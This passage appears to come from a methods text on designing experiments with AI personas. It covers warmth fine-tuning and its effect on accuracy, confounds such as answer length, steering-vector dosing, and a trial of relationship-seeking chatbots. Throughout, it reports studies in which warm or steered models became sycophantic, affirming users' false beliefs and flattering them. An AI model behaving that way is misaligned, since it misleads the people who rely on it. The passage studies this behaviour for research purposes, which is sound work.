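*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) examines the question in the running example, whether warmth makes models less accurate. (Ibrahim and Hafner also worked on the three-week study of sycophantic chatbots described earlier.) The paper defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer positive intent.

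The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to make each reply warmer without changing its meaning or factual accuracy, then compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals. They fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

To check that the models had become warmer, they used a metric called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a small early language model, to calculate whether a text is more likely to follow a phrase such as "My friend said" or one such as "The stranger said". In simplified form:

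warmth = log *P*(text | "My friend said") − log *P*(text | "The stranger said")

The warmth score uses a friend, lover, mentor and idol as warm speakers, and a stranger, enemy, examiner and dictator as cold ones. A casual but unkind text might also score well, since friends write casually. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' answers warmer, which offers some protection against this problem. Scores rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers used the models from that point.

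Every warm model was less accurate than its original. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (MedQA), 8.4 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge (TriviaQA). The average rise was 7.43 points in a logistic regression that controlled for task and model. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these task averages. The gap in error rates widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

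Ibrahim and colleagues then tested four other explanations:

- **General damage.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Length.** Warm answers averaged 734 characters and original ones 877. Longer answers had slightly fewer errors, by 0.32 points per 100 characters. After adjusting for length, the estimated effect of warmth was 6.99 points.
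- **Fine-tuning itself.** The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The change in errors ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. Cold models had significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79% of comparisons.
- **The method of inducing warmth.** System prompts with the same warmth instructions also lowered accuracy, but by less and not as consistently.

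The length figures are consistent with each other. At 0.32 points per 100 characters, a difference of 143 characters comes to 0.46 points, close to the 0.44-point fall from 7.43 to 6.99.

Cold fine-tuning is the most informative of these controls, but the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, direct, concise replies might teach a model to commit to one answer. The difference between the warm and cold models would then reflect both the harm from warmth and a benefit from directness. Comparing the cold models with the originals helps here, since Qwen and GPT-4o changed little after cold fine-tuning.

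Ibrahim and colleagues made their training replies warm partly by using "validating language", which is close to the sycophancy they measured as an outcome. A model trained to validate users may affirm their false beliefs because of that training rather than because it is friendly. The running example's definition of warmth excludes agreement, so some of the 11-point gap would in that case be an off-target change. This matters less for the 7.43-point rise, which occurred on questions where the user had stated no belief.

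### A rival explanation for the warmth effect

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that fine-tuning on these conversations was itself to blame. They rebuilt a larger version of the training set, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. Averaging their results over the three models gives these accuracies on three of the tests used in the *Nature* paper:

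| Test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on original replies | Fine-tuned on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points, and whether the replies were warm made almost no difference. A researcher who compared only the first and last columns would wrongly attribute the whole loss to warmth.

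This doesn't show that the same thing happened in the *Nature* experiment, where cold fine-tuning on the same conversations did little or no harm. Shi and colleagues used different models and about ten times as many conversations, so their training may have overwritten more of the models' existing knowledge. The original and rewritten replies also have different authors, and if the rewriter improved the answers, this could have hidden harm from warmth.

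Another of their experiments suggests that a uniformly warm tone can lower performance. They fine-tuned the models on examples closer to the test questions, with replies that were either warm throughout or had a tone suited to each task. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm models scored 7 to 29 points lower. In the abstract they write that warmth "is not the root cause", but in the discussion they more cautiously attribute the losses to both the training data and the choice of tone, and the combined evidence supports this view.

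Shi and colleagues also tried the warmth prompt from the earlier research. It lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%. They suspect that the long, detailed prompt helped Llama structure its reasoning, which would be an effect of the prompt's detail rather than its warmth.

### Why adjusting for length can mislead

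Answer length is a post-treatment variable, one that the researcher measures after the manipulation and that the manipulation may have changed. Adjusting for it can create an effect where none exists. Suppose a persona halves the length of every answer and changes no errors:

| | Neutral prompt | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 100 words, 10% errors | 50 words, 10% errors |
| Hard questions | 200 words, 30% errors | 100 words, 30% errors |

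Suppose a researcher holds length constant by comparing only 100-word answers. With the neutral prompt, answers of that length are to easy questions and have a 10% error rate, while with the persona they are to hard questions and have a 30% error rate. The persona then appears to raise the error rate by 20 percentage points, even though it has no effect on errors.

Using a regression leads to nearly the same mistake. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, predicting errors from condition and length gives a slope of 0.24 points per word of length. The persona's answers are 75 words shorter on average, so the error rate predicted from their length is 18 points below the observed rate, and the regression counts that difference as an effect of the persona.

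Pairing by question solves this problem. Under both prompts, the error rate is 10% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, so the difference is zero for each kind. Pairing is easy with language models because the same model can answer every question in both conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues used paired tests for their direct comparisons (McNemar's test, which uses only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong). They adjusted for length with a regression that controlled for the task and the model, but not the individual question.

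If harder questions drew longer answers in that experiment, the regression would have underestimated how much a longer answer helps. The figure of 6.99 is therefore less certain than it looks. But a 143-character difference could explain the whole 7.43-point effect only if every 100 characters were worth about 5.2 points, 16 times the regression's estimate.

Pairing estimates only the persona's total effect, which includes any effect it has by shortening answers. To find out how much of the total comes from length, the researcher has to change length separately.

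### Discarding answers and scoring damaged ones

Discarding answers that fail a manipulation check, such as "warm" answers that nobody finds warm, causes the same problem as matching on length. Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions with 10% errors and 500 hard ones with 30% errors, whether the prompt is neutral or warm. Under the warm prompt, its answers sound warm on 90% of the easy questions but only 50% of the hard ones. Keeping only those answers leaves 450 easy answers with 45 errors and 250 hard ones with 75. The error rate is then 120 out of 700, or 17%, compared with 20% under the neutral prompt. Warmth seems to have improved accuracy, but only because most of the discarded answers were to hard questions.

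Applying a check to both conditions and finding equal failure rates doesn't remove the bias, because different questions may have failed in each. A more sophisticated use of the check doesn't necessarily help either. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) tested several methods on simulated survey data, including instrumental variable estimation, which scales up the overall effect to allow for people whom the treatment didn't reach. That method's estimates remained substantially biased even when the check was almost perfectly accurate, because the treatment could also affect the outcome in ways the check didn't measure. Persona prompts can do the same whenever they cause off-target changes.

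The safest main analysis includes every answer. It estimates the effect of assigning the prompt, which may understate the effect of warmth if many answers weren't warm. The pilot should have removed the weakest prompts, though. A researcher who wants a narrower comparison can use the pilot to choose questions on which the model reliably sounds warm, then include all the answers to those questions under both prompts.

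Differences in refusal rates can also distort the comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals except on the conspiracy questions, where refusing counts as correct. If a warm model attempted questions that the original had declined, those questions would probably be hard, and its error rate would rise even if its answers to the other questions were no worse. Reporting the refusal rate and repeating the analysis with refusals counted as errors would show whether this affects the results.

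When steering damages a model's output, the trait score can come from a small, selected share of its answers. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, steered an 8-billion-parameter model and asked it for advice in everyday situations, where each option reflected a high or low level of a trait. They calculated the trait score from valid answers only, leaving out incoherent ones and those that didn't choose an option. For neuroticism, an ordinary steering vector raised the score from 0.21 to 0.93, but only 14.1% of the answers were valid. Zhang, Wang and Su treat this as a failure of the method.

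The score of 0.93 is weak evidence of high neuroticism because only 14.1% of the model's answers were valid. Valid, high-neuroticism answers made up 13.1% of the total (0.93 × 14.1%). The true score could therefore be anywhere from 0.13, if none of the invalid answers would have been neurotic, to 0.99, if all of them would have been. The lower figure is below the starting level. The researchers' own method instead changed a single feature of the model's activations and left 96.1% of answers valid. Its score was lower, at 0.44, but the same calculation puts the true figure between 0.42 and 0.46.

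General benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards six personas, including humorous, passionate and sycophantic ones, and had a judge score the coherence of the text. For five of the six, accuracy on MMLU fell by no more than 0.5%, even at doses that made the text incoherent. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, also failed to track the loss of coherence. Stable benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a steered model's ordinary answers are intact. A researcher should read some of those answers and have a judge score the rest.

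The coherence score also has to be separate from the trait. Izawa and colleagues defined coherence partly as the absence of hallucinations, but hallucination was one of their six personas. Steering a model successfully towards hallucination would therefore lower its coherence score even if its prose stayed clear.

### Controlling length and style

The simplest way to separate length from a trait is to control length in the prompt. The researcher could add "Answer in 150 to 180 words" to both the warm and neutral prompts, check that the average lengths match, and compare errors again. If the gap in errors shrinks from six points to four, brevity probably accounted for about two of the six. The instruction could also interact with the persona, for instance by making a warm model fill the space with reassurance, so the researcher should report results with and without it.

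A hard cut-off is a poor way to control for length because it damages the longest answers. Ibrahim and colleagues capped answers at 300 tokens, roughly 1,200 characters of English. The original models wrote longer answers than the warm models, so the cap probably truncated more of them. If truncation causes errors, this would have made the effect of warmth look smaller than it was.

Another remedy is to have a separate model rewrite all the answers in one plain style before the judge sees them. This suits traits such as honesty, where tone is a confound. It addresses only the judge's bias, because rewriting can't restore a step that a short answer left out. The rewriter may also correct mistakes or delete hedges that were part of the content. People can catch this by comparing the factual claims in a sample of answers before and after rewriting. If the trait is warmth, rewriting would erase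 it, but could still help in scoring accuracy.

### Crossing tone with the trait

A factorial design varies two features independently and tests every combination. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a chatbot either adapted its position to the user's or kept a balanced one, and was either complimentary or neutral in manner. Each participant talked to one of the four versions. An experiment with only a complimentary, adaptive chatbot and a neutral, balanced one could not have separated the effect of the compliments from the effect of adapting to the user's position.

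*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment that crossed sycophancy with a human-like style. These are the estimated effects of sycophancy on participants' ratings in each style, calculated from its regression:

| Rating | Plain style | Human-like style |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.12 | +2.00 |
| Likelihood of repairing the relationship | −1.43 | −1.52 |
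| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.76 | +0.22 |
| Moral trust in the chatbot | +0.55 | +0.01 |

Sycophancy made people surer that they were right and less inclined to repair a relationship, by about the same amount whether the chatbot's style was human-like or plain. It increased moral trust only in the plain style. Trust in the human-like style was already higher without sycophancy, so it may have had less room to rise. An experiment with only one of the styles would have either missed the effect on trust or suggested that it was general.

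In the running example, the researcher could cross warm wording with an instruction to correct mistakes plainly. She might find these error rates:

| | No instruction | Told to correct mistakes plainly |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 10% | 9% |
| Warm wording | 16% | 11% |

Warm wording adds six points without the instruction and two with it. If blind readers find the warm answers equally warm with and without the instruction, warm wording alone probably doesn't explain most of the rise.

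The readers' ratings matter because the four combinations may not be equally easy to produce. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models under sustained pressure tended to give in to the user, whereas models told to put accuracy first became cold and dismissive. A prompt for a warm but firm assistant might therefore produce one that is firm but not warm. The researcher would then have changed both features again, and the 11% would be weak evidence about warmth.

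### Splitting a steering vector and steering fewer components

Steering offers a way to look for confounds inside the manipulation itself. Orthogonalisation can remove an unwanted direction only if the researcher already knows which one to remove. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, describe a way of finding the components first:

1. Record the model's activations for each token in the positive and negative texts.
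2. Match each positive activation with the most similar negative one and subtract, which gives thousands of small steering vectors.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions on a short list. The list had 16 directions, and each vector used about four.
4. Steer the model with each direction and have a judge describe what changes.

A vector computed from medical and general text split into components for cell biology, treatments, research findings and diseases. In one model, another component only increased the use of the word "patients". A vector built from unsafe and safe answers included components for declining requests, which worked against the vector's intended effect. In seven of eight tests, the components had more consistent effects on average than the full vector, although part of the improvement came from choosing the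 best components.

Hiramatsu and colleagues filter out components that they can't interpret or that capture only changes in style and tone. A researcher looking for confounds should keep the stylistic components and examine them. If a warmth vector contains a component that shortens answers, she can steer with that component alone and see how many extra errors it causes. The judge's descriptions of the components are hypotheses, so she should check them by counting words or measuring whatever else the component appears to change.

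Paraphrasing can also test whether a direction tracks meaning or wording. Zhang, Wang and Su reworded their examples and, for each feature, subtracted the number of low-trait examples that activated it from the number of high-trait examples that did. For conscientiousness, the difference stayed about the same (316 before and 329 after, out of 500). For neuroticism, it fell from 274 to 151, which means much of that feature's response had depended on particular words or sentence patterns.

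Researchers can also limit damage by steering a smaller part of the model. Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads in each of two models that contributed strongly to all six personas, and called them style modulation heads. They compared steering only these heads with the usual practice of steering a whole layer's combined output. For the humorous persona in Qwen 2.5 7B, the highest average trait score with coherence at 80 or above was 60.7 when steering the heads and 17.8 when steering the whole layer. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama 3.1 8B. The three exceptions on Llama all involved strengthening a harmful trait. In larger models, such heads were spread over several layers.

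This makes incoherence a less likely explanation for the steered model's behaviour, but it may narrow the claim. Izawa and colleagues say the heads mainly change style and have little effect on facts or on following instructions. Steering them for warmth could therefore be a way to study expressed warmth separately from other changes. If steering left errors unchanged while a warm prompt raised them, the extra errors under the prompt would probably come from something other than its tone.

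## Choosing comparison conditions and setting the dose

The warm prompt's effect on errors is its 16% error rate minus the error rate in another condition. So far the researcher has used one other condition, the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The warm prompt is longer, at thirteen words rather than five, and it also gives the assistant a distinctive character and a purpose. Any of these differences could contribute to the six-point gap, so each needs its own comparison.

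### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison condition | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | The model makes this many errors anyway | Any added text would have the same effect |
| Neutral persona of equal length | Any text of this length and form would have the same effect | Any distinctive character would have the same effect |
| Unrelated persona, such as a tidy assistant | Any distinctive character would have the same effect | Another trait that comes with warmth is responsible |
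| Opposite trait, such as a cold assistant | Any strong change in manner would have the same effect | Coldness has side effects of its own |
| Random vector of equal size | Any disturbance this large would have the same effect | Other meaningful directions would work as well |

Running the model with no persona shows its ordinary behaviour, and repeating that run shows how much of any difference between conditions is noise. *The Quine Test* (2026), an experiment on whether a model's written description of itself can reproduce its behaviour, included such a repeat.

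The same experiment used 529 words about ocean currents as a placebo, which takes up the space of a persona without describing one. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) reports a stricter placebo test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as a financial agent with a mandate that defined its persona. One group of agents received the mandate only at the start, and a second received it again at every step. A third received the initial mandate and then, at every step, regulatory boilerplate that matched the repeated mandate in length and position. The estimated probability that an agent showed its intended persona was 66.5% with the initial mandate alone, 62.7% with boilerplate and 87.3% with the repeated mandate. Repeating other text produced no such gain, so the gain came from the mandate's content.

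The repeated mandate also changed the agents' behaviour, but in opposite directions for different personas. A test that pooled the three personas found no significant difference from the placebo (*p* = 0.72), so each persona needs its own comparison.

A neutral placebo can be too weak a comparison. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave models biographical facts about 15 characters and measured how selectively a model in character protected claims that people of the character's era believed. A character's own facts produced a score of +1.18, facts from the other 14 characters' biographies produced +0.67, and neutral facts of the same length and format produced no protection. A researcher who had used only the neutral facts would have attributed the whole effect to the particular character, although more than half of it came from having any biography at all.

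For the warm assistant, a neutral persona of equal length could be "You are a general, everyday assistant who wants the user to receive answers". An unrelated persona could be "You are a tidy, punctual assistant who wants the user to stay organised". If the tidy assistant gets 14% of the questions wrong, only two points of the warm assistant's six-percentage-point increase in errors are specific to the warm prompt.

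Many experiments compare just two personas. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment on the chatbot Agnes AI. The company randomly assigned 4,865 new users to a warmer, more empathetic persona and 4,721 to a more concise, task-oriented and neutral one. This design is enough for choosing between the two prompts, but it can't isolate the effect of warmth because the personas also differed in brevity. A third group with a warm but concise chatbot would have helped to separate the two effects.

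An opposite persona tests a more specific prediction, as cold fine-tuning did in the warmth study by Ibrahim and colleagues. If warmth causes errors, a cold prompt shouldn't raise the error rate above the neutral prompt's 10%. A rate of 15% would suggest that any strong persona causes errors, though the coldness might also have caused errors by making the answers terse.

### Random and reversed vectors

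Steering raises a further possibility, that a large push to the activations in any direction would change behaviour. To test it, the researcher draws a random number for every entry of a vector *r* and rescales the result to the length of the trait vector *v*:

*r*′ = (‖*v*‖ ÷ ‖*r*‖) *r*

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. For vectors of that many entries, the cosine similarity between *r*′ and *v* will usually be within about 0.03 of zero, so adding the random vector barely moves the model along the trait direction.

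Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, used both random and reversed vectors. Xu used pairs of prompts, one asking for a literal explanation and the other for an analogy, to build a vector for explaining things by analogy. A judge model scored Gemma 2 9B's explanations from 1 to 5 for analogy quality, fluency and how well they addressed the question. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low score reduces it sharply.

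| Intervention | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy vector added | Combined score | 3.22 | 3.94 |
| Random vectors of equal length added | Combined score | 3.22 | About 3.22 |
| Analogy vector added | Analogy quality | 2.74 | 3.53 |
| Analogy vector subtracted, on prompts that invite analogies | Analogy quality | 3.22 | 2.41 |

The random vectors make a general disturbance an unlikely explanation, and the reversal shows that the direction works both ways. Xu's conclusion that the vector is specific to analogies is less certain, because fluency also rose by 0.35 points and relevance to the question by 0.30, compared with 0.79 for analogy quality. The vector may improve explanations in general, or the judge may give higher marks for everything when the analogy is good.

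The random vectors were also a poor guide to the dose at which the analogy vector would cause damage. They left the score unchanged at doses up to 2.0, but the analogy vector made Gemma's output collapse at 1.5 and above.

A steering vector can have a larger effect than a random vector without being specific to its target. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered models to perform simple language tasks. They measured each vector's effect as a share of the gain from copying in activations from a correctly prompted run at every later layer. In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish had an effect of 0.82, and none of four other vectors of equal length exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the vector for changing verbs to the past tense had an effect of 0.54 and a random vector 0.18, but three other structured vectors, including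 one for a different task, scored 0.61 to 0.67. Compared only with the random vector, the tense vector would have looked specific to its task. Persona researchers can check for this problem by also steering with vectors of equal length for a few unrelated traits.

A single random vector may also be unusually weak. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), an experiment on changing sycophancy with vectors for critical and conformist roles, used ten random vectors. If a trait vector were no different from a random one, it would still beat all ten by chance 1 time in 11. Testing this at the usual 5% level therefore requires at least 19.

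A vector that passes these tests may still not represent the concept it is named after, because different directions can steer equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms this for five traits in two models.

### Sampling several wordings and vectors

Even with careful comparisons, the results may apply only to the one warm prompt tested. The psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains it with a thought experiment in which two experimenters compare nouns with verbs, each using different random samples of words. If the first finds a difference, it may come from the particular words chosen, and the second may not find it. To generalise about nouns and verbs, both have to allow for variation between words as well as between people.

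Wordings of a persona prompt also need to be treated as a sample. In an earlier example, five wordings of the warm prompt raised the error rate by 6, 1, 5, 0 and 3 percentage points. If the first wording raises it from 10% to 16%, with 10,000 questions per condition, the 95% confidence interval for that wording's effect is about 6 ± 0.9 points. Across all five wordings, the mean effect is 3 points and the standard deviation is 2.55, so the standard error is 2.55 ÷ √5 = 1.14. With only five wordings, the 95% interval for the mean is 3 ± 3.2 points, which includes zero.

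The general formula shows why more questions don't solve this. With *k* wordings and *n* questions under each,

SE² = *τ*² ÷ *k* + *σ*² ÷ (*kn*)

where *τ* is the spread of the true effects across wordings and *σ* is the noise from a single question. Adding questions shrinks only the second term. With the same spread, the researcher would need about 14 wordings to narrow the interval to ±1.5.

Psychologists now usually handle this with mixed-effects models, as *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes. These models estimate an average effect while allowing for variation between items and between people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adapts them to language models by replacing people with separate sessions and items with prompts. It also recommends letting the effect vary between items when each item appears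 in more than one condition, as in the running example.

A study can sample several values of one feature while keeping another fixed. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) used ten prompts to separate variation due to wording, model and repeated sampling. Every prompt asked for uses of a plastic bottle, so the results generalise better to other wordings than to other objects.

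*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* suggests, through its results for native-speaker personas, that a claim about an effect's direction may need fewer wordings than a claim about its size.

An experiment also needs more than one steering vector, because Braun found that the effects of steering varied widely with all seven types of training prompt. The researcher could build several warmth vectors from separate sets of texts and report the average effect and its spread.

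### Finding the usable range of doses

If a manipulation works well, the trait rises steadily with the dose while coherence holds. The usable range ends where the output begins to degrade. These invented results for a warmth vector show why the limit matters:

| Dose | Warmth (0–100) | Coherence (0–100) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 92 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 91 | 11% |
| 1.0 | 70 | 91 | 12% |
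| 1.5 | 78 | 74 | 19% |
| 2.0 | 61 | 40 | 35% |

Up to a dose of 1.0, the error rate rises by one percentage point for every ten points of warmth. At that rate, the warmth at a dose of 1.5 would account for an error rate of 12.8%, so most of the jump to 19% probably comes from damaged output. The researcher should stop at 1.0. Before she looks at the errors, she should also decide how much loss of coherence she will accept.

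A steady rise with the dose doesn't rule out off-target changes, because sycophancy might rise just as steadily as warmth. The experimenter should therefore measure neighbouring traits at every dose. If warmth levels off while errors and sycophancy keep climbing, sycophancy explains the later errors better than warmth does.

Real dose curves are often less orderly. *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports that trait expression typically rises and then falls as the dose increases. The 35-billion-parameter agent in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* showed three patterns:

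- Steering for autonomy and deference had a growing effect until the output suddenly collapsed.
- Steering for tool use made performance worse at middling doses, then produced a new and stable kind of behaviour at high ones.
- Steering for persistence and risk calibration only suppressed the agent's usual questions to the user, without putting any other action in their place.

Neither the vector's length nor the layer predicted which pattern would appear. A multiplier that is safe in one experiment may be useless or destructive in another. Frising and Balcells got gibberish at multipliers above 0.4. In Xu's experiment, Gemma collapsed at 1.5 while Qwen was still improving at 2.0. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, the critical-role vectors worked best on Gemma at 2,000, but some conditions on Qwen degraded at 500. These numbers depend on the vector's length and the scale of the model's activations,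 so the researcher has to find the usable range separately for each vector and model.

For the same reason, comparing two steering methods at equal multipliers makes little sense. *Persona Dosing* (2026) holds both methods to the same quality threshold, comparing the highest trait score each reached with average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. Ordinary steering vectors scored 41.9 on Llama, 64.0 on Qwen and 68.2 on Gemma, and the new method scored 75.1, 82.3 and 86.0. Picking the best of many settings tends to inflate such scores somewhat, so a researcher who picks a dose this way should measure the trait again on new questions.

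High doses can expose a confound that was too small to notice at low doses. About 10% of the length of Xu's original vector came from the direction for the word "Imagine", which often opens an analogy. This component overwhelmed the output at doses above 2.0. Xu removed it by orthogonalisation before running the tests described above.

A dose can also be far larger than any change that occurs in the model without intervention. The vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference in activations between ordinary prompts with and without the task. When scaled down to the size of that difference, they had almost no effect. If a warmth vector is that much larger than the difference between warm and neutral prompts, its effects may not resemble those of ordinary warmth.

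### The relationship-seeking vector

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) carried out many of these checks before a large experiment on how relationship-seeking chatbots affect people. Their definition of relationship-seeking covers human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and relationship-building, such as gradually disclosing more about itself and showing investment in the user.

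Three language models wrote pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, which gave 15,896 training examples and 245 test examples. The vector was trained directly rather than calculated by subtracting average activations. An algorithm adjusted it so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and the avoiding ones less probable, while subtracting it did the reverse.

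The researchers trained 32 vectors at various layers of two Llama 3.1 models. Using automated measures, they tested multipliers from −20 to 20 and found that the models were stable between −2 and 2. GPT-4o then scored outputs within that range for relationship-seeking and coherence. The vector they chose, from layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model, best combined a strong effect with little loss of coherence.

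In the calibration study, 297 people rated and ranked conversations at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. Their ratings of relationship-seeking rose roughly linearly with the multiplier, while coherence ratings showed no significant trend. On 12 benchmarks, most scores stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's at multipliers between −1 and 1, but deteriorated more at ±1.5. The trials therefore used multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

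Participants could have undone the manipulation by asking the chatbot to change its style. Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, including "act more like a tool". At multipliers of ±1.5, the steered model's relationship-seeking score shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.9 to 4.5 points for prompted models. The unsteered Llama model was also easy to change, so the steered model's resistance came from the steering vector.

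The two trials enrolled 3,534 adults in the UK. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to their assigned version every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it once. The main analysis of the four-week trial compares people with positive multipliers to people with negative ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
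| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 |

The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Appeal and attachment peaked at a multiplier of 0.5. After a month, the two groups showed no detectable difference in emotional or social health.

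### How far the manipulation supports the conclusions

Adding and subtracting the same vector disturbs the activations by equal amounts, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the difference between results with positive and negative multipliers. Usefully, the calibration also tested the dose on people instead of relying on a judge model.

The target score in the calibration was an average of six ratings: sociable, sensitive, warm, personal, human-like, and friend rather than tool. Its steady rise shows that the combination increased, but not how much each trait contributed. The trials therefore support conclusions about relationship-seeking as a whole, not about warmth alone. The trials also used the friend-or-tool rating as an outcome, where it showed the largest difference in the table. That result is better read as a second manipulation check than as an effect of the manipulation.

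The off-target ratings in the calibration covered only coherence, clarity and grammar. They make garbled output an unlikely explanation for the results, and the near-zero difference in helpfulness suggests that participants weren't simply reacting to better answers. But people did not rate how much the chatbot agreed with them or flattered them, or how long its replies were.

Agreement is a specific concern because sycophancy in the benchmarks rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, and their main comparison is between average multipliers of about −0.75 and 0.75, half the benchmark's span. If sycophancy rose linearly with the multiplier, the two groups' chatbots differed in sycophancy by about 26 percentage points.

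A chatbot that takes the user's side may seem more understanding and be harder to give up, whether or not it tells jokes or claims to have feelings. The trials can't show how much of the increase in likeability, perceived understanding and attachment came from sycophancy and how much came from the persona's other traits. The dose curves help a little, because sycophancy kept rising with the dose while appeal and attachment fell between doses of 0.5 and 1. More sycophancy can't explain that fall unless people also tire of too much of it. Adding a group that uses a vector trained on pairs of replies that agree equally with the user would test the question directly.

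The comparison with prompting has a different flaw, because it changed the model along with the method. Each step in the multiplier raised the steered Llama's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points, whereas equivalent steps in a prompt raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.83 and GPT-4o's by 0.78. The two prompted models differed by 1.05 points, more than Claude differed from the steered Llama, so the model clearly matters. Kirk and colleagues would have needed to prompt Llama as well to show that steering gives finer control. The flaw weakens one argument for their method but doesn't affect the trials, in which everyone talked to the same underlying model.

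The central causal finding still holds because Kirk and colleagues assigned people to the versions at random. The vector therefore caused the differences in how people responded, however we label what it changed. The null result for health also holds for the combined effect of everything the vector changed. The 95% interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect over four weeks was probably small. Harm from sycophancy and benefit from friendliness could still have cancelled out.

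There is also strong evidence that people rated the relationship-seeking versions as less engaging over time and the relationship-avoiding ones as more engaging, but the reason is less certain. People may have tired of the friendliness or of the flattery. The evidence that a month of use creates more attachment than a single conversation is weaker, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

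Using GPT-4.1's scores, Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their model at a multiplier of 0.28. The results may still not apply to commercial chatbots, because users might respond differently to two models that have the same score but differ in sycophancy or human-likeness. The trials also included many people but tested only one vector in one model. A smaller trial with a second vector, built from different texts, would show how much the findings depend on the first.

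## What a result supports, and how to report it

Kirk and colleagues showed that their vector changed how people responded to a chatbot, but not how much of the change came from sycophancy. Economists and epidemiologists face the same problem when they can randomise something that influences a cause but not the cause itself. They call what they randomise an instrumental variable, or instrument. An assigned persona is an instrument because the researcher controls the prompt or vector directly and controls the trait only through it.

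### The persona as an instrument

A valid instrument is assigned at random, changes the cause of interest, and affects the outcome only through that cause. The last condition is called the exclusion restriction. A warm prompt meets it if the prompt adds errors only by making the model warmer. Random assignment is easy to arrange with a language model, and a manipulation check shows whether the trait changed. Discriminant checks can show that the exclusion restriction is false, but they can't prove it true, because the prompt may have changed something nobody measured.

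*Instrumental Variables* (2014), an econometrician's review, treats the exclusion restriction as the method's most critical and most disputed assumption. One of its examples is a letter to doctors about flu vaccination. Some patients would have been vaccinated whether or not their doctor received the letter, so the exclusion restriction would be false if the letter affected their health by prompting actions other than vaccination.

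Assume again that effects add up. Let *a* be the rise in the target trait and *b* its effect on the outcome per point, and let *d* and *g* be the same quantities for an off-target attribute. The total effect is then *ab* + *gd*. To estimate the effect of one point of the trait, the researcher divides the total by *a*:

(*ab* + *gd*) ÷ *a* = *b* + *gd* ÷ *a*

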